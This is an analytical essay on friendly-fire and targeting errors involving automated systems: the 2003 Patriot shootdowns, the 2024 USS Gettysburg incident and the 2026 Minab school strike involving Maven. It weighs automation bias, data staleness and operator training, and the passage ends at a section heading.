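The 18 per cent is the share of US Patriot engagements in which the target was friendly. The chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft that came within range was very small. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in the 30-day campaign, so Patriot shot down an aircraft on roughly one sortie in 20,000, though many of those flights may never have come near a battery.

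Both numbers are correct, and they differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles across 41,000 sorties, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly a third of what the screens showed as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. A crew told that the system is right 99.99 per cent of the time would not know this, and would probably fire at all of them.

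The 18 per cent figure also comes from only 11 engagements, two of which were errors. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the figure is not a reliable prediction of the error rate in another war. It still showed that something was badly wrong. The board nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened their areas and none of the nine did any damage.

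The board was more critical of identification friend or foe (IFF). It found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had put enough effort into fixing it. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". In a third friendly-fire incident in the campaign, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

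### What changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest change. After the F/A-18 was lost, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its own controllers. This protected aircraft, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can ask for permission. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the coalition suffered no losses as a result. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire in 2017.

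The British fixes addressed faults that the Tornado's crew could not see. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a controller check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure triggers a cockpit warning. An airborne check would probably have exposed the problem hours before the jet came near a Patriot battery, without anyone needing extra knowledge.

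Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, was worried about what he called his operators' "absolute trust in automation" and invited Hawley's team to find out where it came from. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades never fully fixed the problem, and information about it did not reach operator training or the units' procedures. Similarly, before the Dhahran attack in 1991, the project office had the data to warn crews properly but did not.

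Hawley cautioned against putting too much blame on the operators, since engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years before. He also quotes the Army's board, which thought Patriot "too lethal" for crews whose training had met only a limited standard. The two views are broadly compatible, because the crews did not set that standard. His team recommended more expert crews and a redesign of the operator's role, so that soldiers would make the final decision to fire. The Defense Science Board made similar recommendations, including training crews on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on.

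The Army made some of these changes. It added oversight to the firing decision, released new software, and put incidents like those of 2003 into training, although it didn't lengthen the training much. Instructors also began to teach operators to query the system for information that might confirm or contradict its classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

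Querying would have helped somewhat in the Tornado case. An operator who examined the track's height, speed and course might have asked why a missile was descending towards an allied runway, and asking would have used up part of the minute in which the classification would probably have changed. Querying would have helped less in the F/A-18 case, because a false track can have a convincing speed and course, and all the answers come from the radar that produced it. To detect a false track, an operator needs an independent check, such as a different radar covering the same area of sky.

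In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley reports that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when a test departed from its script and operators faced a situation they had not trained for. The tests caught these errors before anyone died, but they suggest that crews had learned to handle a repeat of the 2003 accidents better than unfamiliar situations.

### USS Gettysburg, 21 December 2024

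The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which carried Aegis, was in charge of air and missile defence for the *Harry S. Truman* aircraft carrier group. On the evening of 21 December 2024, the group launched its first strike on the Houthi movement in Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. Like Patriot's crews, the group faced a real threat. According to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, it shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

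*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from the Navy's redacted investigation. At 23:23 GMT (already 22 December in the Red Sea), with most of the aircraft back aboard the carrier, *Gettysburg* detected two incoming tracks, which were F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to land. An officer responsible for air defence, the tactical action officer and the captain all took part in the decision to fire. A minute later the ship announced that it was engaging and fired an SM-2 missile in what the captain believed was self-defence. About 40 seconds after that, it fired another at the trailing jet.

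The first jet was flying at 300 knots, had descended through 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Its two crew members watched the launch and assumed the ship was firing at a drone or a cruise missile. Then the SM-2 turned towards them, and they ejected just before it struck. Rescuers recovered both. The crew of the other jet switched on the afterburners and came close to ejecting too. The motor of the missile fired at them burned out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind their jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

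#### A degraded picture

Three systems should have identified the jets, and the ship deployed with known problems in all of them, according to Shukla. They were IFF; Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity; and a system that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

In the week before the shootdown, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day. In the last five hours, the equipment failed five times. The crew reset it each time without telling the strike group, whose standing orders required every ship to have a fully working IFF. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several faults. Sometimes the display held old replies or left out Mode 5 altogether. Sometimes the software did not match a reply to its shared track, so a jet could answer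 correctly and still appear on the screen without an identity.

Link 16 had also been unreliable for weeks. It went down at about 18:00 that evening and came back just after 21:00, Marine Corps Times reports. The radar plane overhead had faults, and *Gettysburg* had reduced its own radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the shots. That may help explain why two jets that had been flying for some time appeared as new tracks.

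Sailors aboard knew that IFF kept failing, and several told the investigators so. But The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch in the combat information centre changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators did not know about the fault. When they saw two tracks labelled "unknown", the people on watch also believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed.

The investigators called this an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. An example with invented numbers illustrates how much such a belief can matter. Suppose that one in 20 unidentified tracks approaching a ship is hostile, that the rest are friendly, and that a hostile missile never answers IFF. If friendly aircraft fail to answer only once in 100 queries, silence raises the chance that a track is hostile from 5 per cent to 84 per cent. If the ship is losing half of the friendly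 replies, silence raises it only to about 10 per cent, but an operator who does not know about the fault could reason correctly and still put it at 84 per cent.

#### Seven days out of 45

*Gettysburg* had spent little time with the ships and aircraft it was supposed to protect. It operated with the strike group on seven of the 45 days before the incident, and rejoined it in the Red Sea three days before the incident. According to Shukla's account of the investigation, it was with the group on 23 per cent of the days the carrier flew aircraft in the first three months of the deployment. One official in the strike group told the investigators that a two-day exercise had been too short to try something, find that it didn't work and try again.

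The separation affected the plan for that night. Members of the air wing could not recall anyone from the air-defence command at the strike briefing. *Gettysburg*'s crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the distances at which responsibility for a target would pass from fighters to the ship. When commanders then sent some of the strike jets to help defend the group, the captain was surprised and called his superiors with his concerns.

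Responsibility was also divided between a commander on the carrier, who controlled the fighters, and *Gettysburg*, which controlled the missiles. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, blames much of the accident on this division and argues for a single authority over airspace and air defence. He is writing partly about an Indian dispute over low-altitude airspace, but the missing slides support his argument.

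The strike group used "command by negation", which lets a subordinate act unless a superior countermands the action. This resembles Patriot's automatic mode at the scale of a fleet, because the shot goes ahead if the superior does nothing. On the carrier, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the ship had reported as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer in charge of the carrier's watch gave no order to cease fire. The two launches were less than a minute apart, so by then the order could only have protected other aircraft.

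The friendly symbols on the carrier also suggest that its display identified the aircraft correctly while *Gettysburg*'s crew was still misidentifying them. The investigation found "multiple data points" from which the crew should have recognised the aircraft as friendly. Asking the carrier would have been an independent check, and a quick one if the two crews had been used to talking to each other.

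### The findings and the repairs

The Navy released the redacted investigation on 4 December 2025. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that the investigation blamed the captain most heavily and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". It also faulted people above and below him for missing warning signs, keeping quiet about concerns or relying too much on the ship's technology. The investigators believed that the captain had lost track of the situation and his team could not help him recover it, but that he had the ability to understand and reduce the problems with both the equipment and the crew.

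The captain, Justin Hodges, left the ship in January 2025, at the end of a standard two-year tour according to the Washington Times. The public version of the investigation does not show whether the Navy punished him. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the strike group.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives only three causes: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that a subordinate who sees a mistake speaks up and keeps speaking up. The release does not mention IFF or Link 16, but Navy officials told reporters the same day that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. They said the Navy had spent more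 than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis, many of them in its software.

That is hard to reconcile with an account that mainly blames a poorly prepared crew. If the same fault existed on many ships, many crews were at risk of misreading a silent track, and *Gettysburg*'s crew met circumstances in which doing so was nearly fatal. The captain could still have done better with what he had. Ships' crews often work with broken equipment, and part of his job was to find out what was broken before relying on it.

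The Navy also started 15 initiatives across its combat training, led by its centre for surface and mine warfare tactics, but the number doesn't show what they changed. A useful initiative would make crews practise with a partly broken IFF without warning them, because the hardest part is realising that it is faulty.

### Would more training have prevented these accidents?

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the Tornado, uses a method of accident analysis in which the person controlling a process works from a mental model of it. Accidents tend to happen when that model no longer matches the process. This describes both the Patriot director and *Gettysburg*'s captain well. The director misunderstood what his own order would do. The captain understood his order and meant to fire, but he did not know how little he could learn about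 the target from his screens.

The rule the director missed was simple, but no school could have added the standby arrangement to its syllabus in time. Commanders adopted it only after the Tornado was lost on 22 March, and the F/A-18 was lost 11 days later, on 2 April. The unit had to teach the arrangement on the spot, and whoever ordered it needed to make sure that every tactical director had practised with it.

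Even if the director had known that his order would cause a launch, he might still have given it, because he thought a ballistic missile was on its way. Knowing would have let him pause, but a pause would have saved the pilot only if the false track had disappeared or someone had questioned it.

On *Gettysburg*, a better course on IFF would have helped less. Operators who could explain every type of failure would still not have known that the equipment had failed five times in the last five hours unless the previous watch told them. A proper handover takes a few minutes, as does a report to the strike group, which could then have ordered the ship to confirm any unidentified track with the carrier before firing.

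The investigators were probably right to stress training with the carrier. A crew that has watched many evening landings knows what a returning jet looks like on the radar. It would expect stragglers and refuelling aircraft after the main group had landed, and a descent towards the carrier at 300 knots would look familiar. Most anti-ship cruise missiles fly a good deal faster. This experience gives the operator other evidence to weigh when the IFF receiver shows no reply. More days at sea with the carrier would have made the shootdown less likely, whereas more hours at a console ashore might have changed little.

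The Tornado case falls between the two. The Patriot crew needed to practise with false alarms and to know how broadly the software defined a missile, and the Army could have taught both before the war. But the battery also lacked a data link and the aircraft lacked a working transponder, and either one might have prevented the accident without any change in the crew's training.

The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was responsible for the Tornado shootdown, and the British inquiry listed factors ranging from software criteria to the routes that aircraft followed home. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the British transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. Each country's investigators found some fault with their own side,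 but Central Command's emphasis was convenient for the US Army, which had fired the missile.

The people who broke a rule or made a visible decision attracted more criticism. The Army's board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for failing to stop a launch, and the Navy's investigators judged *Gettysburg*'s captain against everything he could have known. Much of that information was in a logbook, on another ship's display or in the memory of sailors who had just gone off watch.

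## Target-selection software: Maven and the strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's target database still listed the building as part of a naval base. Staff ran that entry through Maven with the rest of their target list, and nobody who handled the list afterwards removed it. The building had been a school for years, so the error could have been found long before the strike, whereas the crews of the Patriot batteries and the *Gettysburg* had very little time to recognise a friendly jet.

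### What Maven takes in and what it produces

Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and documents. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel who ran the project in its early years, as saying that staff without such software spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Automating the gathering could give analysts much more time to question each target. But CSIS also says the thousand targets of the war's first day were ten times what was possible before Maven, so commanders seem to have used much of the time saved to strike more targets.

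US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, acknowledged in February 2024 that it had used Maven's detection models, which label objects in images, to help find targets for strikes. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, notes that those strikes hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it gives no error rates for the models, and without them an outsider can't judge how far to trust the labels.

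The platform also uses large language models to summarise documents, answer analysts' questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An analyst can catch a wrong label on an image fairly easily, because the image is on the screen. But to find out whether a summary has left out an important sentence, the analyst has to read the original document, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

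Accounts differ on how much of a role the language models play in choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can have the system generate lists of targets by type, rank them by importance and produce new lists after each round of strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used, does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a ranked list of points of interest is close to a target list.

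The AI model in the software can also change. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. An operator who has learned where one model tends to make mistakes may have to learn this again for its replacement.

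### From a database entry to an approved strike

The Minab site came into Maven as an entry on a list, whereas a truck driving out of a tree line would come in as a detection. Albergotti (2026) describes the site as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The US has built its list of such targets over decades. Central Command maintains the list, and military lawyers examine it.

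The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the whole military, supplied the label for the Minab building. According to The New York Times, officers at Central Command are responsible for checking what the agency sends them. When the data is old, intelligence officers should compare it with newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which provides satellite imagery.

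Staff then fed the entry into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. They spoke to Bloomberg for the investigation that also appeared as the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work includes judging how well each target serves the operation's aims, which is separate from checking whether the database still describes the target correctly.

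According to Albergotti, reviewers are supposed to look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images, though the military experts he spoke to did not know whether anyone had asked for one at Minab. Alhurra reports that analysts must also estimate the risk to civilians before anyone authorises a strike, and that if the estimate is high enough, the decision goes to a more senior level. But the estimate depends on what the analysts think the building is, and they have no reason to count schoolchildren if they think it is a naval facility.

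Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all traditionally handle a target, but their checks add much less protection if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose each of these six groups would notice one bad entry in three. If they all worked from different evidence, the chance that all six would miss a bad entry would be (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent. If they all relied on the same database entry, they would tend to miss the same mistakes, and the chance would stay close to the 67 per cent for a single check.

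### Wrong outputs and wrong records

An operator who suspects a recommendation has to look in different places depending on where the error arose:

| Source of the error | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection model | A yellow box labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher | The image itself, or another sensor |
| Language model | A summary omits a report that a base has closed | The original documents |
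| Ranking | A minor depot appears above a missile site | The commander's priorities |
| Database record | A school still has a military label | Recent imagery, public information, the age of the entry |

The error at Minab was in the building's record. Planners wanted to hit the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on the first day, so the recommendation would have made sense if the building had still belonged to that force. Similarly, an artillery computer given the wrong target altitude correctly calculates a firing solution for the wrong point. To check the Minab recommendation, a person needed to ask how old the record was and look at a recent picture. Knowing how Maven's detection models work would have helped little.

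An artillery operator can do this check more easily, because the observer's original message contains the right figure. A Maven user has no single original to compare against, and the most important fact at Minab was in a tool not connected to the targeting database.

### How the school stayed on the list

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the naval base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the building were gone, that it had three public entrances, that a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and that the walls were painted blue and pink. Just Security adds that the school had been online for years. According to Albergotti, it also appeared in a search of Iranian business listings.

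In 2019, at least one American analyst noted that the site appeared to have changed, but logged the remark in the separate tool, so the main database still labeled the site as military. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter signed by 25 senators cites press reports that staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, again without updating the database. Kaine (2026), one of the signatories, wrote in his own letter that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a legitimate target.

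Those later reviews may have done harm, because an entry that has passed several reviews looks more reliable than one that has passed none, even if every reviewer only looked at the old label. The Free Press Journal, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, reports that the inquiry examined databases, imagery, communications and computer logs and found that the staff involved were highly confident that the site belonged to the Guards.

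The age of the information is less certain than most accounts suggest. The Free Press Journal cites a report that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old, which did not show the school. But a picture from around 2019 should have shown the fence and the sports field. In July, CNN reported that, according to its sources, the records were more than ten years old. This fits better, because an image from before 2016 could show an undivided compound. Alternatively, officials may have had the newer picture and not recognised what it showed.

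In the weeks before the war, analysts had thousands of entries to update and could not finish. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which summarises the CNN report, says they started with moving targets and sites that threatened US forces. Fixed buildings came later, and nobody updated the Minab entry. Updating moving targets first helps analysts locate them, because a missile truck can move within hours, but it delays checks on whether buildings are still military, and a building's use can change in ten years.

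A specialist in civilian harm might have caught the mistake. These specialists map the civilians around a target and look for safer ways to strike it. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials told Bloomberg that no member of the civilian-harm team looked at Minab, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Central Command team from ten people to one, and partly because the military had chosen not to involve the team in planning. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the command later refilled a few posts to help with the Iran campaign. It is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site, but it was the closest thing the process had to an independent check, because the reviewers' job was to look for civilians rather than to confirm a naval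 base.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

On 7 July 2026, CNN reported that the military's databases had carried warnings that information on some Iranian targets was years out of date and needed rechecking, and that senior commanders had approved the strikes anyway. Harici, Straight Arrow News and Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, repeated this, and the senators' letter of 13 July refers to it as reporting "from this week". None of them adds an independent source for the warnings.

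All of these accounts therefore rely on one CNN report and its three unnamed sources. CNN stood by the report nine days later, when Cohen restated its main points in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the three sources said that commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, and that this directly contributed to the strike on the school. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

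Straight Arrow News identifies the two databases as the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the newer Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which uses AI and should eventually replace MIDB. Harici adds that MIDB dates from the 1980s and relies on manual data entry, and that the move to MARS is years behind schedule. Both systems indicated that information needed updating before use, and a senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list.

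If CNN's sources are right, the people who took the decision understood the problem well enough. "It was obviously old info," one source told the network. Better training on the software would not have changed much, because the commanders had the warning and decided that speed mattered more. They may also have seen it very often. If much of the information behind the opening targets was over ten years old, as CNN reported, a warning about age would have appeared on many entries and would not have singled out the school. (A later section takes up the evidence on whether warnings work.)

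These warnings are harder to reconcile with the Bloomberg account, in which some staff at Central Command expected Maven itself to flag stale information. The warnings may have appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screens where other people worked. Someone who saw a recommendation without a warning could then have assumed that the record was sound, while a commander elsewhere had already overruled the warning. Neither account establishes this, and the two groups may simply have made different mistakes.

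### Human error or overreliance on AI

Officials' first explanations did not blame AI. In March, people familiar with the preliminary findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to common human error in wartime. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who collect intelligence and study satellite photographs. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have prevented it.

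This explanation is convincing about where the false label came from. Project Maven began in 2017, and the fence was up by 2016, so the entry was probably out of date before the project existed. The same kind of error happened long before modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners, assuming the CIA had verified the site, ordered a strike that killed three Chinese citizens.

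But the origin of the label does not explain why everybody missed it in 2026. Officials who later spoke to Bloomberg described a series of missed opportunities. They said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old information or contradictions in the intelligence behind a target. The officials did not know why staff expected this. A plausible guess is that a program that merges so many sources looks as if it also compares them.

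Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". A spokesperson said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They also said that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

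Palantir may well be right about the contract, but that is of little help to an officer who has never read it and believes that the program checks dates. After the strike, Palantir built a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. A check like the one the staff had imagined was therefore technically possible, but Maven apparently did not have it, at least in that form, on 28 February.

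Klare connects the debate to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other available evidence. That fits part of what happened, since staff accepted a recommendation that a recent photograph would have contradicted. But they also seem to have treated the absence of a warning as meaningful. The crew of the *Gettysburg* drew a similar conclusion from a silent IFF receiver, not knowing that it was faulty. If Maven did not check the age of its records, the absence of a warning carried no information. An instructor could explain this in a sentence, even in the eight-hour Maven course that the next section describes.

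The two explanations are therefore compatible. Intelligence staff let a record go out of date, and other people later trusted a platform to detect the error. The people offering each explanation also had an interest in where the blame fell. Palantir sells the software, and the Pentagon had just made it central to its operations, so neither would have welcomed a finding against it. Officials who may share blame for the strike have a reason to blame the software. These interests do not make any of them wrong, but they are a good reason to wait for the computer logs.

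### What the government has published

Very little of this account comes from official documents. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that he called the inquiry complex because, he said, the school sat on an active cruise missile site. Even if there were missiles elsewhere in the old compound, that would not explain why the database labelled a fenced-off school as a military building. Airwars (2026) notes that as of June the US had not formally admitted causing civilian harm, although it had said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the Guards' base. Airwars counted at least 157 dead, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults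 were killed.

The claims about the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings and the reliance on Maven all come from anonymous sources. So does the finding that the US was responsible, but it has much stronger support. The Washington Post (2026) separately confirmed the preliminary finding with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and the US is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. An official also told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The senators ask good questions in their letters, but the letters draw on the same press reports and add no new evidence.

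Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and the command kept them. Cohen reports that the military also never ordered the third stage of its usual damage assessment, in which analysts go through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official told him that the inquiry was meant to replace this stage, but another source said the military could have done both at once. Central Command also limited access to the interviews with service members to a handful of officers, although the material could have helped commanders who were still striking Iran avoid similar mistakes. Information about misclassified tracks similarly did not reach the people who trained Patriot operators.

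In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the mission's report as 18 pages long and not binding. The mission found that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a legal duty covered in a later section. The Pentagon had still not published its own report when the Bloomberg investigation appeared soon afterwards. A 22 November story from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), reports that Iran has gone to court in the US and four European countries. It does not mention any release of the Pentagon's findings.

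### One target every 86 seconds

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This is the rate at which weapons hit their targets. It does not show how long anyone had to review each target, because most of the review should have happened earlier.

Lopez (2026) reports in *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* that Caine said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning, and that hundreds of the targets were preplanned. Different people can also review different targets at the same time. The average time per review is the reviewers' total working hours divided by the number of reviews they have to complete.

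If 50 reviewers each worked two 12-hour days before the attack, they would have 1,200 hours in total. If each of the 1,000 targets needed three separate reviews, they could spend 24 minutes on each review. Ten reviewers would have just under five minutes. These staff numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public, but depending on staffing, the same strike rate could allow a careful review or only a superficial one.

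Adding staff does not help at a step where one person has to review every target. A commander who approves all 1,000 targets alone, over two 12-hour days, has 86 seconds for each (the match with the strike rate is a coincidence). Harici reports that every target needed a senior officer's approval, but not how many officers shared the work. If only one or two did, they could hardly have done more than read a summary of each target, and the quality of their decisions would have depended on what the summaries contained.

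Months of planning also do not guarantee that anyone had looked at a particular building recently. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, in the last days of February, shortened the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, accepted that haste can lead to errors but told Bloomberg that rushing to hit preplanned targets is different from responding to an attack. The US chose the date of this operation, so in principle it could have chosen a later one or struck fewer targets on the first day.

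A basic check would have been quick. If one person needs ten minutes to open a recent satellite image and search for the site online, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, which 14 people could do in one 12-hour shift. A proper revalidation takes longer, and analysts had thousands of entries to review. But a ten-minute check would probably have been enough at Minab, where a picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the schoolyard.

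The slower pace later in the war may be more worrying. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes. Planners had prepared many of the first day's targets long in advance, but they had to find new ones as the fighting went on. Alhurra cites reports that US forces had "largely exhausted" their pre-approved list after 13 nights of strikes. Staff have had less time to examine the newer targets, although these are also less likely to be out of date.

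### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known public claim about how long a review lasts concerns the Israeli army. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, described reviews of about 20 seconds before the army authorised a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said that the army had checked a sample of Lavender's results and found it right about 90 per cent of the time.

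At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A check that only establishes whether the person is a man would remove the women but none of the wrongly marked men, however experienced the officer was.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The Guardian then reported on a recording of a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, where an officer from Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that searched for people who resembled known militants. The talk makes the army's denial harder to accept in full. The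 officer did not say how long anyone spent on a review, so the 20-second figure still depends on the unnamed officers' accounts.

A reviewer of the Minab target could have found the mistake with one recent photograph. But to decide whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, an analyst may need to know whom he calls, where he works and whether the phone linked to him is his. Nobody can establish that in 20 seconds, even with longer training.

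## How long operators are trained, and what they learn on the job

Operators' training before they work on their own ranges from six hours for the US Army's basic Maven course to the 31 months or more that an Israeli officer needed to qualify on Patriot. The two jobs are so different that this gap alone does not show who is better prepared. An operator's ability to catch errors probably depends less on the length of training than on whether someone, in a course or in the unit, has shown them what a wrong output looks like.

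### How long preparation takes

The most detailed public figures on training come from *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006), which compared US Patriot crews with Israeli ones and with American "en route" air traffic controllers, who direct airliners between airports. The table adds newer figures for Ukrainian soldiers and Maven users.

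| Job | Year of figure | Courses | Time in the unit before qualifying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | 2006 | About 4 months | As little as 4 months | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | 2006 | 19 weeks | As little as 4 months | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot senior enlisted operator | 2006 | 6 months | 4 to 12 months | 10 to 18 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | 2006 | 15 months | At least 16 months | At least 31 months |
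| US en route controller | 2006 | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |
| Ukrainian Patriot soldier | 2023 | 10 weeks, then more in Europe | None specified | More than 10 weeks |
| Maven basic operator | 2026 | 6 hours | None specified | 6 hours |
| Maven application builder | 2026 | 40 hours | None specified | 40 hours |

The training times for US Patriot operators are estimates from conversations with experts, whose answers varied. Enlisted US operators spent more than half of their 19-week course on maintenance, which left less than ten weeks to train for the air battle. Israeli operators trained only for the air battle.

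Hawley and colleagues point out that the Israelis and the air traffic service prepared people for more than three times as long as the US Army did. The Israeli figure of 31 months is for officers, who first served as enlisted operators and then took a basic officers' course, so it covers two jobs and some general military training. Enlisted Israeli operators reached the senior grade in 10 to 18 months, which is much closer to the Americans' nine months.

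A new Israeli officer spent a year in the unit, training on simulators, before joining a crew that responded to real alerts. Operators there retook practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty. At the academy for air traffic controllers, each student had about two instructors, one to coach and one to check particular skills.

More recent figures for American training are less precise. PBS's *Ukrainian troops to train on Patriot missile system in Oklahoma* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, said in January 2023 that Patriot training normally takes several months. Militarnyi's *Ukrainians outrun Patriot SAM training schedule* reports that Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington put it at several months to a year for a beginner. Both statements fit the 2006 estimates, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened the training much.

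Hawley and colleagues think eight or nine months is too short. They rely on the psychologist Donald Norman, who estimated that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in any complex activity. Eight months at 40 hours a week is about 1,400 hours. But Norman's estimate is a rule of thumb, and other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours because they define an expert differently. His estimate does not come from measuring how often Patriot operators miss a false track, so it is weak evidence for how long their course should be. Hawley and colleagues do not go as far as calling the Israeli or the air traffic system the right answer.

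### Ten weeks for Ukrainian crews

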